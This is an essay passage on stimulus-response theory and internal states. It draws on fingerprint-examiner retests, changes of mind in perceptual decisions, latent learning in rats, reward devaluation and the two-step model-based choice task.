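In a mirror-image string, such as "abba", the second half repeats the first half backwards. Suppose an automaton has to check strings in which each half is ten letters long and every letter is "a" or "b". There are 1,024 possible first halves. If the automaton has fewer than 1,024 states, at least two first halves leave it in the same state. It will then give the same verdict on both when the same second half follows, even if that second half mirrors only one of them. Adding an eleventh letter to each half doubles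 the number of states it needs. No finite number of states is enough for strings of every length, whereas checking parity takes two states however long the string is.

People can't check mirror-image strings of every length in their heads either. Most could manage three letters each way, but hardly anyone could manage forty. A person without paper is no better at this than a finite automaton, so the mathematical limit doesn't show that people can do something a chain of stimuli can't.

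Thomas Bever, Fodor and Merrill Garrett used mirror-image strings for a different reason in 1968, when they argued that associationism has a formal limitation. The strings follow a simple rule: adding the same letter to both ends of a mirror-image string produces another one, so "bb" becomes "abba" and "abba" becomes "babbab". They held that an association can connect only items that could themselves occur in the behaviour. Because the rule refers to "a mirror-image string" and not to a particular letter or sound, they concluded that no set of associations can express it.

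Suppes dismissed their proof as "a melange of confusions from end to end" without saying what the confusions were. He could fairly have objected to the restriction, since the silent responses in his own account don't have to occur in outward behaviour. But the argument is good against a behaviourist who accepts the restriction.

Experiments can also test whether someone has learned the rule or just a list of links. Rogers and Hauser describe experiments in which people are given sample strings that follow a pattern and are then tested on new strings, only some of which follow it. If the new strings are longer than any in the sample, a list of links learned from the short ones may give no answer. Someone who has grasped the rule can go on, using pencil and paper if the strings get too long to work through in her head.

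Paper makes things much easier for the behaviourist, because marks on paper are outer stimuli. To check a string, a person can cross out the first letter, see whether the last one matches, cross that out too and go back to the beginning. This takes only a few habits. Suppes mentioned that a universal Turing machine, an idealised device that can carry out any computation on an unlimited tape, needs only seven states. So a person with a modest number of conditioned links could in principle compute anything computable, if she had enough paper and patience. (Language models gain computing power in a related way when they write out their working.)

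When she checks "abba" in her head, something inside her has to hold the letters, as the paper did, and let her go back over them. Suppes went on to consider learners of this kind in 1975, describing a machine with registers, which are stores for strings of symbols. Its instructions can add a symbol at one end of a store, delete one from the other end, or jump to another line of the program if a certain symbol comes first. Given unlimited storage, these three sorts of instruction are enough for any computation. The learner's task is then to write "internal programs". By this point Suppes and Bower were describing much the same thing.

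### Stimuli or states?

A stimulus-response theorist therefore faces a dilemma about what can count as an inner stimulus. One option is to admit only what conditioning theory allows, such as the feel of a movement or a reduced version of an outward response. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the word "thunder" gets its meaning from an inner response it evokes, which is a small part of a person's reaction to real thunder. Fodor (1965), in *Could meaning be an rm?*, attacked theories of this kind. If each inner response belongs to just one outward reaction, the theory is just the claim that the word has become conditioned to that reaction, with part of the response unobserved. If an inner response can belong to several reactions, it doesn't determine what the word means. A slight start, for example, could be part of someone's reaction to thunder, a gunshot or a slammed door.

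The restricted version also fails to explain the pianist's fast finger movements, and its supporters can only guess that the passenger on the bus responded silently to the blue car.

The other option is to let any inner event count as a stimulus, including a count, a stored string or a line of a program. The theory can then match whatever people do, but only because "stimulus" now covers everything the internal-state view calls a state. Suppes readily accepted this, writing that whether one calls the learner's hidden steps responses or internal states is "a matter of terminology and not of substantive theory".

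The behaviourist's best answer is to stop arguing about what to call internal states and ask where they come from. Miller and his co-authors supposed that people have plans, and Bower supposed that people select them from memory. Suppes complained that cognitive psychologists mostly study what is already in the head and show little interest in how it got there. His own models at least include an account of learning, in which a few general rules of conditioning turn a learner that only guesses into one that can add.

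For some skills, this answer also lets us identify the hidden stimuli independently of the response they are supposed to explain. A child who now carries silently used to say "carry one" aloud, and her teacher heard it. If the silent version does the same job, a behaviourist can predict before she starts that saying something else while she adds will cause mistakes mainly in the columns that follow a carry.

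The answer is much less convincing for skills that nobody teaches aloud, such as ordering the sounds of a sentence. It also depends on conditioning being fast enough, which Suppes hadn't shown. He said that human beings start with "a very rich structure for learning", though he thought a learner could in principle do without it. He renamed his position neobehaviourism and was happy to let it contain "a dazzling array of mental furniture". A neobehaviourist can accept that people have goals, tests and stored plans, and disagree with Miller only about how they acquire them.

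## What a changed verdict on unchanged evidence shows

A neobehaviourist who accepts goals, tests and stored plans has an easy answer to the case of the referee who rejected a paper and recommended it a week later. Her inner state could have changed during the week. Supporters of the activity view may feel that this leaves out the important part, because she seems to have reconsidered the paper and corrected herself. Their argument goes like this:

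1. If the evidence alone fixed a verdict, the same judge would always reach the same verdict on the same evidence.
2. Judges sometimes reach different verdicts on the same evidence.
3. So something besides the evidence helps to determine the verdict.
4. That something is a directing and evaluating activity, which is not itself a reaction to stimuli.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If S is the evidence, step 3 refutes the fixed map R = f(S), but Pavlov had already refuted it by showing that conditioning changes a dog's response to the same stimulus.

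Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A man who steps on his bathroom scales twice in a minute may read 71.2 kilos and then 71.6. His weight hasn't changed, so something else affects the reading, perhaps a worn spring or the way he stood. The changed reading isn't evidence that the scales thought again. Step 4 would follow from step 3 only if we could rule out everything else that can change a verdict, and there are quite a few such things.

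| Source of the reversal | What might have happened to the referee |
|---|---|
| Noise | The paper was close to her borderline, and small random variations in her judgement put it on one side and then the other. |
| Changed surroundings | A colleague mentioned over lunch that the author was very good. |
| Evidence taken in but not yet used | She had read the appendix just before writing her first report, too late for it to affect her verdict. |
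| Changed bodily state or memory | She was tired the first time, or has since forgotten an older paper that made this one look unoriginal. |
| Changed standards | She has spent the week reading much worse papers and now expects less. |
| A reason found by thinking again | While washing up, she realised that an assumption on page 2 closes the gap she had seen in the proof on page 9. |

Several of these could be at work at once. The colleague's remark is an external stimulus, so it fits Watson's account, and tiredness also fits his wide definition of a stimulus. Only the last row clearly describes evaluative thought, and even if she did find a reason, her finding it could still have had a cause.

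### The error in line 4

A proof-reader checks a page about a bridge. Line 4 gives the year it opened as 1932, and line 20 gives the year it closed as 1930, after ten years of use. The author had written 1920 in line 4. The proof-reader passes the page, then rereads the unchanged page after lunch and marks the mistake.

The proof-reader may have missed the date in the morning. Readers' eyes land on some words and skip others, so the same page can stimulate them differently on each reading. Dewey's point about the candle applies here, because the proof-reader's eye movements help determine what stimulates him. If he did miss the date, the evidence was unchanged only in the sense that the page was the same, since different light reached the part of his eye that sees sharply enough for reading.

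Or he may have noticed 1932 in line 4 and found nothing wrong with it because he hadn't yet reached line 20. He would then have finished the page having taken in both dates without comparing them, and returned to line 4 after lunch already knowing that the bridge closed in 1930. He could also have been reading for spelling in the morning and for sense in the afternoon. In that case, a different set led to a different response to the same date, as it did with Ach's digits.

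In another version, he never rereads the page. He is on the bus home when he thinks, "Hang on, it closed before it opened." This version suits the activity view best, because he got no new information about the bridge on the bus. But he had read both dates and could have remembered them.

All these histories lead to the same correct mark in the margin, so an editor can't tell from the mark which one occurred. If his eyes skipped the date in the morning and happened to land on it in the afternoon, his second verdict is better than his first, but he has not evaluated the first.

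### Fingerprint examiners, seven months later

Fingerprint examiners are good subjects for this question because researchers can give them the same prints twice and know from how they collected the prints which pairs match. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier test. Each examiner received 25 pairs they had already judged, but wasn't told so. Each pair contained a print of the kind people leave by accident at crime scenes and a cleaner print from a known person. Examiners could identify a match, exclude a match or reach no conclusion.

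Examiners who had correctly identified a match did so again in 236 of 265 cases, or 89.1 per cent. They reached no conclusion in 20 of the others and switched from a match to an exclusion in only 9. They repeated 426 of 470 correct exclusions and reached no conclusion on the other 44. So when these experts changed their verdicts, they mostly changed their minds about whether the prints were clear enough to support a conclusion.

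The changes were also concentrated on pairs that examiners had originally disagreed about. This part of the retest included 389 matching pairs. On 257 of them, all the examiners had originally agreed about whether to identify a match, and at least one examiner later changed that decision on only 2. On the other 132, where examiners had disagreed, at least one changed their decision on 44. Examiners repeated 92 per cent of the identifications they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, and 69 per cent of those they had rated difficult.

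This looks like noise in borderline cases. Ulery and colleagues suggest that print quality varies continuously while the examiner has to give one of a few answers, so a slight difference can change the answer. The examiner might notice different features the second time, or notice the same ones and judge them more strictly. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite work showing that an expert's perception of a print varies from one occasion to another even before any comparison. An examiner can therefore base her verdicts on different perceptions of the same print.

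Seven months of extra experience probably explains little of the examiners' inconsistency. During the first test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice within hours or days. Their two judgements of whether it was good enough for an identification matched 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.7 per cent after seven months, so most of the inconsistency was already present within days.

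One result does look like self-correction. The retest included 226 matching pairs that the same examiner had wrongly excluded earlier, and examiners repeated only 68 of these errors. They apparently corrected the other 70 per cent, or at least withdrew them, since the most common new answer was "inconclusive".

But chance alone can produce this sort of improvement. A hypothetical examiner with a 9 per cent chance of wrongly excluding any matching pair, whatever she said last time, would make about 90 errors in 1,000 pairs. On a retest she would avoid about 82 of those errors but make about 82 new ones among the 910 pairs she got right before, so her error rate would not change. In the real retest, examiners also made new false exclusions, and after allowing for the different mix of pairs, Ulery and colleagues found no significant net change in the error rate. The real examiners did repeat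 30 per cent of their errors, far more than the hypothetical examiner's 9 per cent, so their mistakes weren't pure chance. Some examiners made many more mistakes than others.

Examiners also differ in how much evidence they require before reaching a conclusion. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the disagreement between examiners to unwritten individual decision thresholds. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, propose a way to estimate how much of the indecision comes from the examiners and how much from the items. Suppose a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do, the indecision comes entirely from the examiners. It comes entirely from the items if all eight give that answer for the same quarter of the items and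 never for the rest. Real results fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate the examiners' share by dividing the variance between examiners by the sum of that variance and the variance between items.

They applied this to the earlier fingerprint test and to a study of bullets. Fingerprint examiners reached no conclusion on between 25 and 85 per cent of their items, while the range for firearms examiners was from none to more than 90 per cent. Laboratory rules may be part of the reason. The FBI doesn't let its examiners rule out a match on the basis of a bullet's individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model, and other laboratories may have the same policy. An examiner who moved to such a laboratory could change her verdict on a bullet without seeing anything new or finding any fault in her earlier reasoning.

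These comparisons are between people, so they can't show how often one person's threshold moves. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), which covers 14,224 responses from 156 examiners, can't show this either. It does show that other examiners reproduced only 15 per cent of wrong exclusions and none of the wrong identifications, so the prints alone rarely forced these mistakes. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes a procedure that could help detect a shift in one person's threshold. Examiners see a small part of a print and make a decision, then see a little more and decide again, over 13 stages. If the same examiner went through the series twice and committed to a conclusion several stages earlier the second time, that would suggest her standard had dropped.

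### The Madrid story

Ulery and colleagues tried to minimize outside influences, whereas Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) deliberately introduced one in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. Their participants were five experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year without knowing when.

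A colleague showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in 2000, during ordinary casework, but said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing. Two other experienced examiners, who didn't know about the experiment, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The experts could take as long as they wanted and were told to ignore the background story.

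One expert again found a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without the story. The retest by Ulery and colleagues is a rough substitute. If each of the five had had an 11 per cent chance of abandoning a correct identification anyway, the chance of four or more doing so would be about one in 1,500. The examiners and prints were different, so this figure is only a guide, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

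*A Biased Opinion* reports that irrelevant information, the supposed result of a DNA test, swayed people more when the fingerprint comparison was harder. How much context affects working examiners is still uncertain. OSAC (2025), a US body that develops standards for forensic science, lists the question as a medium-priority research need.

The Madrid experiment is a fairly good case for a behaviourist. The experimenters specified an external stimulus, the story, beforehand and predicted which way it would shift the verdict. Chomsky's complaint that theorists identify the stimulus only after the response therefore doesn't apply here.

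It is less clear that the experts' evidence was unchanged. The prints were the same, but a colleague had told them that this pair was a famous mistake, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to expect a non-match. The experts were wrong to let this affect a judgement that was supposed to rest on the prints alone. Still, changing a verdict because you trust a colleague is different from changing it at random. The experiment can't show whether the experts inferred a non-match from what they were told or simply began to notice more differences after hearing it.

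### Reversals after the display has gone

Some changes of mind take less than a second. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) showed three people a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drifted left or right. Each person reported the direction by moving a handle towards a target on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so no new evidence appeared on the screen during the movement. Yet on some trials the hand set off towards one target, curved round and finished at the other. Most of these reversals corrected a mistake.

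The explanation is that the dots vanished before the brain had finished using them. Signals take time to get from the eye to the decision process, and the command to move takes time to reach the hand. Together these delays came to 300 to 400 milliseconds. Information from the last few hundred milliseconds of the display therefore arrived too late to affect the first choice, but it could still change that choice afterwards.

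The researchers could check this because the dot motion was partly random and they knew exactly what had been on the screen. On trials where people reversed their choice, the early motion favoured the first choice and the late motion favoured the final one. This counts against the idea that people were rethinking the early evidence or had moved their hand the wrong way by accident.

In the model that Resulaj and colleagues used, a person adds up evidence as it arrives, with evidence for "right" counted as positive and evidence for "left" as negative. Suppose he chooses "right" if the total reaches +10 or "left" if it reaches −10. He keeps adding after he chooses, and to overturn a choice of "left", the total has to climb by 14, to +4, before a deadline. These figures are invented, but in the fitted model the total also had to change sign before a person changed his mind. Suppose also that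 the dots are moving right, a batch of evidence arrives every 50 milliseconds, and the deadline comes six batches after the choice.

| Batch | Evidence | Running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | None yet |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | None yet |
| 3 | −4 | −6 | None yet |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | None yet |
| 5 | −2 | −10 | Left |
| 6 | +2 | −8 | Left |
| 7 | +4 | −4 | Left |
| 8 | +3 | −1 | Left |
| 9 | +1 | 0 | Left |
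| 10 | +5 | +5 | Right |

If batch 10 had been +2 and batch 11 had been +1, the total would have stopped at +3. The person would have stuck with "left", even though the evidence as a whole slightly favoured "right". Resulaj and colleagues also tried a model in which people go by the final total, but its predicted reversals were too frequent and came too late.

The model explains why reversals tend to correct mistakes. When the dots are moving right, the late evidence usually favours "right", so it overturns a wrong first choice more often than a correct one. The model also explains why reversals were most common when the motion was moderately strong. Weak motion seldom produces enough late evidence to cross the second threshold, and very strong motion seldom leads to a wrong first choice.

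So a running total and two thresholds are enough for a person to reverse a verdict, and improve it, without finding a reason or reviewing anything. The running total is a state, since a batch of +5 changes the verdict when the total is 0 but not when it is −8.

Late evidence doesn't account for every quick reversal. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, the experimenters asked 11 people to respond only after the display had ended. The participants still changed their minds on about 3 per cent of trials, and 72 per cent of those reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the display ended, which is rather late for a signal still travelling from the eye. The participants may have reconsidered what they remembered, or noise may have continued to change their running total of evidence.

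Reversals also depend on things that have no bearing on the answer, such as motor effort. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reported this effect and again found that reversals tended to improve accuracy. More recently, *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* reported that patients changed their minds on about 10 per cent of trials when they were under no time pressure and the display stayed on the screen. A model that kept accumulating evidence after the first choice could predict when these reversals would occur.

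None of this closely resembles what happened during the referee's week. Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need additions to explain a change of mind that depends on retrieving a memory or adopting a new decision policy.

### Learning by thinking

The referee at her sink is closer to the cases that interest the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, she describes four ways people can learn without observing anything new: explaining something to themselves, simulating it in their heads, comparing it with something else and reasoning about it. For example, most people who hear that the left-hand gear in a row of three is turning clockwise can work out which way the right-hand one turns by picturing the gears.

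This seems paradoxical because the thinker gains new knowledge using only what she already knew. Lombrozo answers that thinking makes information accessible in a form that the person can use. Someone may know that it is Wednesday, and that she shouldn't park in a certain car park on Wednesdays, without realising that she shouldn't park there today. Once she puts the two facts together, she can steer away from it. Similarly, converting a number from Roman to Arabic numerals makes it easier to tell whether it is odd or even, though the number hasn't changed.

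The referee knew the assumption on page 2 and the step on page 9 when she wrote her first report. She had not connected them. Lombrozo's account also explains why not. Any set of beliefs has endless consequences, and a person with limited time can't work them all out in advance, so she works out some of them when she needs them. (Lombrozo gives a language model's correction of its own arithmetic as another example.)

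People can also find fault with their own reasoning. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people judged arguments about solutions to reasoning problems. Some of the arguments were their own from earlier, but they didn't know that. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time and their own valid ones less often.

This is closer to evaluation than anything in the fingerprint studies, since the participants had to judge whether an argument was any good. But the arithmetic of the 1,000 fingerprints applies here too. Someone who ignored her earlier argument, solved the problem afresh and was right two-thirds of the time would also reject two-thirds of her invalid arguments and only one-third of her valid ones. To rule this out, we would need to know whether people's answers were better overall after they had judged the arguments. The surroundings had also changed,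 because the participants were now judging arguments they didn't recognise as their own. Skinner might have welcomed that detail, since he thought people edit their speech by reacting to it as listeners.

### Is the first verdict a new stimulus?

A behaviourist can make a more general reply to the argument from changed verdicts. When the referee picks up the paper again, she has already read and rejected it. Her first verdict was a response, and if she remembers it, it is now a response-produced stimulus. The total stimulation is therefore different the second time, and the behaviourist would expect a different response. Lombrozo leaves a similar possibility open when she asks whether learning by thinking might use the same mechanisms as learning from observation, with thoughts and mental images serving as "internally generated observations".

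The reply blocks the argument if "the same evidence" means the same total stimulation, since step 2 is then false. But on this definition nobody ever meets the same evidence twice, because every second reading comes after a first one. The claim that the same stimuli always bring the same response would then be compatible with anything anyone did, so it would predict nothing. Whether the referee accepted the paper or rejected it again, the behaviourist would say that her earlier verdict had changed the stimulus.

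"Evidence" is better defined as whatever bears on whether the verdict is correct. For the referee, that is the paper and what she knows about its subject. Her verdict of "reject" last Tuesday is not evidence about the proof. On this definition, judges do reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and step 3 stands. The behaviourist can accept step 3 and say that the referee's first verdict was one of the things other than the evidence that acted on her.

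That is a reasonable claim if he also says what effect the first verdict should have on the second. A remembered "reject" would seem to make her more likely to say "reject" again, because she has already practised giving that response to this paper. If he expects the opposite effect, perhaps because the editor was displeased, he needs to say so before she rereads the paper. An experimenter could test this with fingerprint examiners by reminding only half of them of their verdicts from seven months earlier. In the actual retest nobody reminded them, and each had seen about 100 pairs in the first test, so they probably didn't remember most of their first verdicts.

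A behaviourist could instead say that the new stimulus was the referee's silent remark, "But they assume that on page 2." This is more promising, because the remark plausibly did change her verdict. But the behaviourist's critics would say that in making this remark, the referee found a reason. The behaviourist still has to explain why that remark came to her, and why it overturned the verdict when a silent "But I like the title" would not have.

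### Telling evaluation from noise

Three kinds of observation would help to show whether a reversal came from evaluation or from noise.

One test is whether reversals improve accuracy. It requires someone to know the right answer, which is possible for fingerprints and dots but harder for a referee's opinion of a paper. It also requires counting the reversals that replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* reports that people changed their minds on 23.91 per cent of trials. They corrected an error on 18.53 per cent of all trials and spoiled a correct answer on 5.38 per cent, so accuracy rose from 66.95 to 80.10 per cent. Random reversals would not have produced this gain, so it counts against pure noise. But it doesn't show that anyone evaluated a verdict, because the later part of the display favoured the final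 answer. People were using more evidence and need not have reconsidered what they had already seen.

It would also help to know whether people find a reason before they reverse their verdict. Asking them afterwards is not enough because, as Lombrozo notes, people's explanations of their own behaviour often fail to match what caused it. She gives the example of a child who checks inside his shoe because he has seen his family do it, but who says, when asked, that he is looking for spiders. An experimenter should get the reason on record before the verdict changes. The proof-reader could underline whatever strikes him as he reads. If he underlines 1930 in line 20, goes back to line 4 and only then changes his verdict, it is much less likely that his eyes merely happened to land on the date. Ulery and colleagues suggested something similar for fingerprints, with examiners marking on the image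 the features they relied on.

The most informative test is to take the reason away. Suppose the editor tells the proof-reader that line 20 is wrong and the bridge closed in 1942. If he marked line 4 because of line 20, he should now withdraw the mark, or at least want to check the date. If the editor instead corrects the spelling of the architect's name, the proof-reader should leave the mark. If noise had caused his original change of verdict, he would be no more likely to withdraw the mark after the first correction than after the second. If he keeps the mark after losing his reason for it, he may have another reason that he hasn't mentioned, or he may have invented the one he gave.

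The referee could take the same test. A colleague might show her that the assumption on page 2 doesn't cover the case on page 9 after all, so the gap in the proof is open again. If she goes back to recommending rejection, but would not have done so over a misprint in the bibliography, that is good evidence that her second verdict rested on her belief that the assumption covered the case. But it would be odd to use this to support the strong form of the activity view, since the colleague would have changed her verdict by telling her something.

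## Experiments that change a goal or a value while the stimulus stays the same

An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food and then, in a different place, makes the food disgusting to it. This takes away the rat's reason for pressing but changes neither the lever nor the rat's practice at pressing it. If the lever alone triggers the press, the rat should keep pressing, but if the rat presses to get the food, it should stop.

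Counting lever presses tests the stimulus-response view more sharply than asking people how they think, because the view's supporters and opponents predict different numbers of presses. Watson and Lashley could fit a chain of responses to almost anything a thinker reported, and their opponents could just as easily find a purpose in it.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an early experiment of this kind in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen dead ends. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer mistakes as the days went by. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for ten days, then found it on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, on day 12 these rats did as well as the rats that had been fed every day, although they had eaten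 in the maze only once.

Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had been learning the layout all along, but had no use for it until there was something to eat. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it was awkward for theorists who thought that rewards create the links between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. If they were right, a single meal would have had to change the connections for the whole maze.

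But the late-fed rats may have had some reward before day 11. *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself, which would explain why even the rats that never found food improved a little. Small rewards could have formed weak links that had more effect once the rats found food. To use invented figures, suppose that the right turn at some junction has a strength of 3 and the wrong turn a strength of 2, and that expecting food makes a rat four times as eager, which multiplies both strengths by four. The strengths become 12 and 8, and the gap grows from 1 to 4, so the rat makes fewer mistakes without having learned any new turns. Hull's anticipatory goal response could produce this eagerness. Latent learning therefore refutes the theory that every link needs a substantial reward, but it does not refute the sufficiency claim.

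How rats explore an empty maze also affects what they learn. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) discusses an experiment by Karn and Munn, who gave groups of rats different experiences before rewarding them. One group explored the maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where the food would later be. Other groups only got used to being confined. These differences significantly affected later learning.

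A successor representation is a record of which places an animal usually reaches from each place. If food turns up somewhere, every place that usually leads there becomes more attractive at once. The record depends on the routes the animal has taken, so it is less than a complete map. But it links each place to other places rather than to turns, so it already contains more than the sufficiency claim allows.

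The evidence that rats have a complete map is weaker. Tolman also reported that rats in what became known as the sunburst maze could take a shortcut they had never tried. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, analysed the attempts to repeat this and found that the result replicated poorly, with little evidence of shortcutting.

### Spoiling the food

Adding a reward may simply make a rat more active. Spoiling a reward it already works for avoids this problem. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, and after a few rounds these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever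 again, now without receiving pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

The test had to be run without pellets, because a rat that pressed and tasted one could have become less inclined to press, as a stimulus-response theorist would expect. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are nasty. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that a change in an outcome's worth should directly affect an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its present needs. Researchers call an action goal-directed if it passes this test, and a habit if the animal carries on regardless.

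Suppose that, after training, pressing the lever has a value of 10 for the rat. The rat might simply store this figure and keep no record of where it came from. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a standard rule for updating stored values, which in its simplest form is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much each new experience counts. The rule changes the value of pressing only when the rat presses. If the experimenter makes the food worth −5 in another cage, the stored value of pressing is still 10.

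If α is 0.2, one press that produced the spoiled food would lower the stored value from 10 to 10 + 0.2 × (−5 − 10) = 7, and it would take five such presses to bring it below zero. A press that produced nothing would lower the value to 8, but it would do the same in a rat that still liked the food. A stored value therefore can't explain why the two groups behaved differently when no food came.

Alternatively, the rat could store "press leads to food" and "food is worth 10" separately, and compute the value of pressing when it sees the lever. If the food's value drops to −5, the computed value of pressing also drops to −5, even if the rat hasn't touched the lever again. Researchers call stored values model-free and computed ones model-based, because computing a value requires a model of what leads to what.

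### Could an anticipatory response explain it?

Hull's mechanism can explain the result with one lever and one food using only stimuli and responses. A trained rat salivates slightly at the lever, which helps to evoke the press. It also salivates when it later eats the pellets and falls ill, so the feel of salivating becomes linked to nausea. Back at the lever, the rat salivates a little, feels a little sick and presses less, without needing to taste another pellet.

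This explanation is harder to apply when the rat has a choice. In some experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses that produced drinks with different flavours. The experimenters then paired one flavour with illness. In a test without drinks, the rats were less likely to make the response that had produced that flavour. If the surroundings had just made them queasy, every response should have become less likely.

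A behaviourist therefore has to suppose that each response has its own anticipatory response, specific to one flavour. Hull could accept this, since he had said much the same about Tinklepaugh's monkeys. But this anticipatory response would now record which action produces which outcome, and its effect on behaviour would change as soon as the outcome's value did, so it would play the same role as "press leads to food" in the computed value. The behaviourist account would still add something if experimenters could record these small responses and show that blocking them makes a rat insensitive to the change in value.

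So rats can act on the present value of food they can't see or taste, which is a simple form of valuation. But this doesn't support the strong form of the activity view, because an injection changed the food's value to the rats, and the experimenters knew beforehand whether that would make them press more or less.

### When practice takes over

The stimulus-response view fits the results better after long training. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with a lot of practice kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, as they should if the lever and its surroundings had come to trigger the press. Many psychologists concluded that animals have a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that practice shifts control from the first to the second.

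Practice doesn't always have this effect. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed. The rats remained goal-directed, and their sensitivity to the food's value appeared to grow with training. Long training can evidently produce habits in rats, but whether it does seems to depend on details that nobody has fully worked out.

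Such habits have been even harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's practice pressed less. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect in five experiments, two of which closely copied Tricomi's.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Amount of practice compared |
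|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a left or right pedal to protect the wrist on that side. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants they had done so. On average, people reduced their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent, and to the other signal by 2 per cent. Extra practice made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing a habit, because people who had 48 practice trials adjusted somewhat less than people who had 4. But people who had 96 adjusted about as well as those who had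 4, so the effect didn't grow with practice.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training. The teams suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that more practice has no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full of chocolate may be glad to earn some for later. The researchers had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money, and then told them that one of the pictures would cost them money. Three days' training produced no more habitual pressing than one day's. The researchers also sorted the students by how much they adjusted to the change. The group that adjusted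 more had 71 students, 40 of the 52 trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one. Students who rated the costly picture as less unpleasant tended to adjust less, so some of them may have misunderstood the instructions. Persistence alone doesn't show that someone is acting from habit, because the person may still want the outcome.

A different kind of test didn't detect habits in humans either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) left the reward as good as before but arranged that responding would prevent it.

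People may still form stimulus-response links. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick and others in which people learned four responses to four stimuli and then had to swap two of the responses. People who had practised for four days made more of the old responses than people who had practised for one session, but only when they had very little time to respond. Apparently the old response was still ready, but people could stop it when they had more time.

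A behaviourist could call this a race between a quick response and a slow one, and could correctly add that the announcement about the gold bars and the instruction to swap responses were both external stimuli. But "gold will reduce your money" doesn't mention a key, so to act on it, a student had to know which image on the screen led to gold. (The researchers excluded 16 people who hadn't learned this.) The announcement affected key presses only in combination with what the student had already learned, much as the illness did with the rats.

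### Two choices in a row

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the same reward can affect stored and computed values in opposite ways. A person first chooses between two options, say Left and Right. Left usually leads to a green screen and Right to a yellow one, but each sometimes leads to the other screen. *Active inference and the two-step task* gives the probabilities as 0.7 and 0.3. On the coloured screen, the person makes another choice, which either pays or doesn't. The chances of being paid drift over time, so the person has to keep learning.

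Suppose someone chooses Left, happens to land on yellow and wins. If she relies on stored values, she should choose Left again, because Left has just paid. If she computes them, she should see that yellow has become more attractive and that Right is the better way to get there. For example, if green and yellow were both worth 0.4 and the win raises yellow to 0.6, the computed values are

Left = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

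Right = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The opposite happens if she lands on yellow and loses, because Right then becomes the worse choice.

| What happened after she chose Left | Stored values favour | Computed values favour |
|---|---|---|
| Green screen, win | Left | Left |
| Yellow screen, win | Left | Right |
| Green screen, loss | Right | Right |
| Yellow screen, loss | Right | Left |

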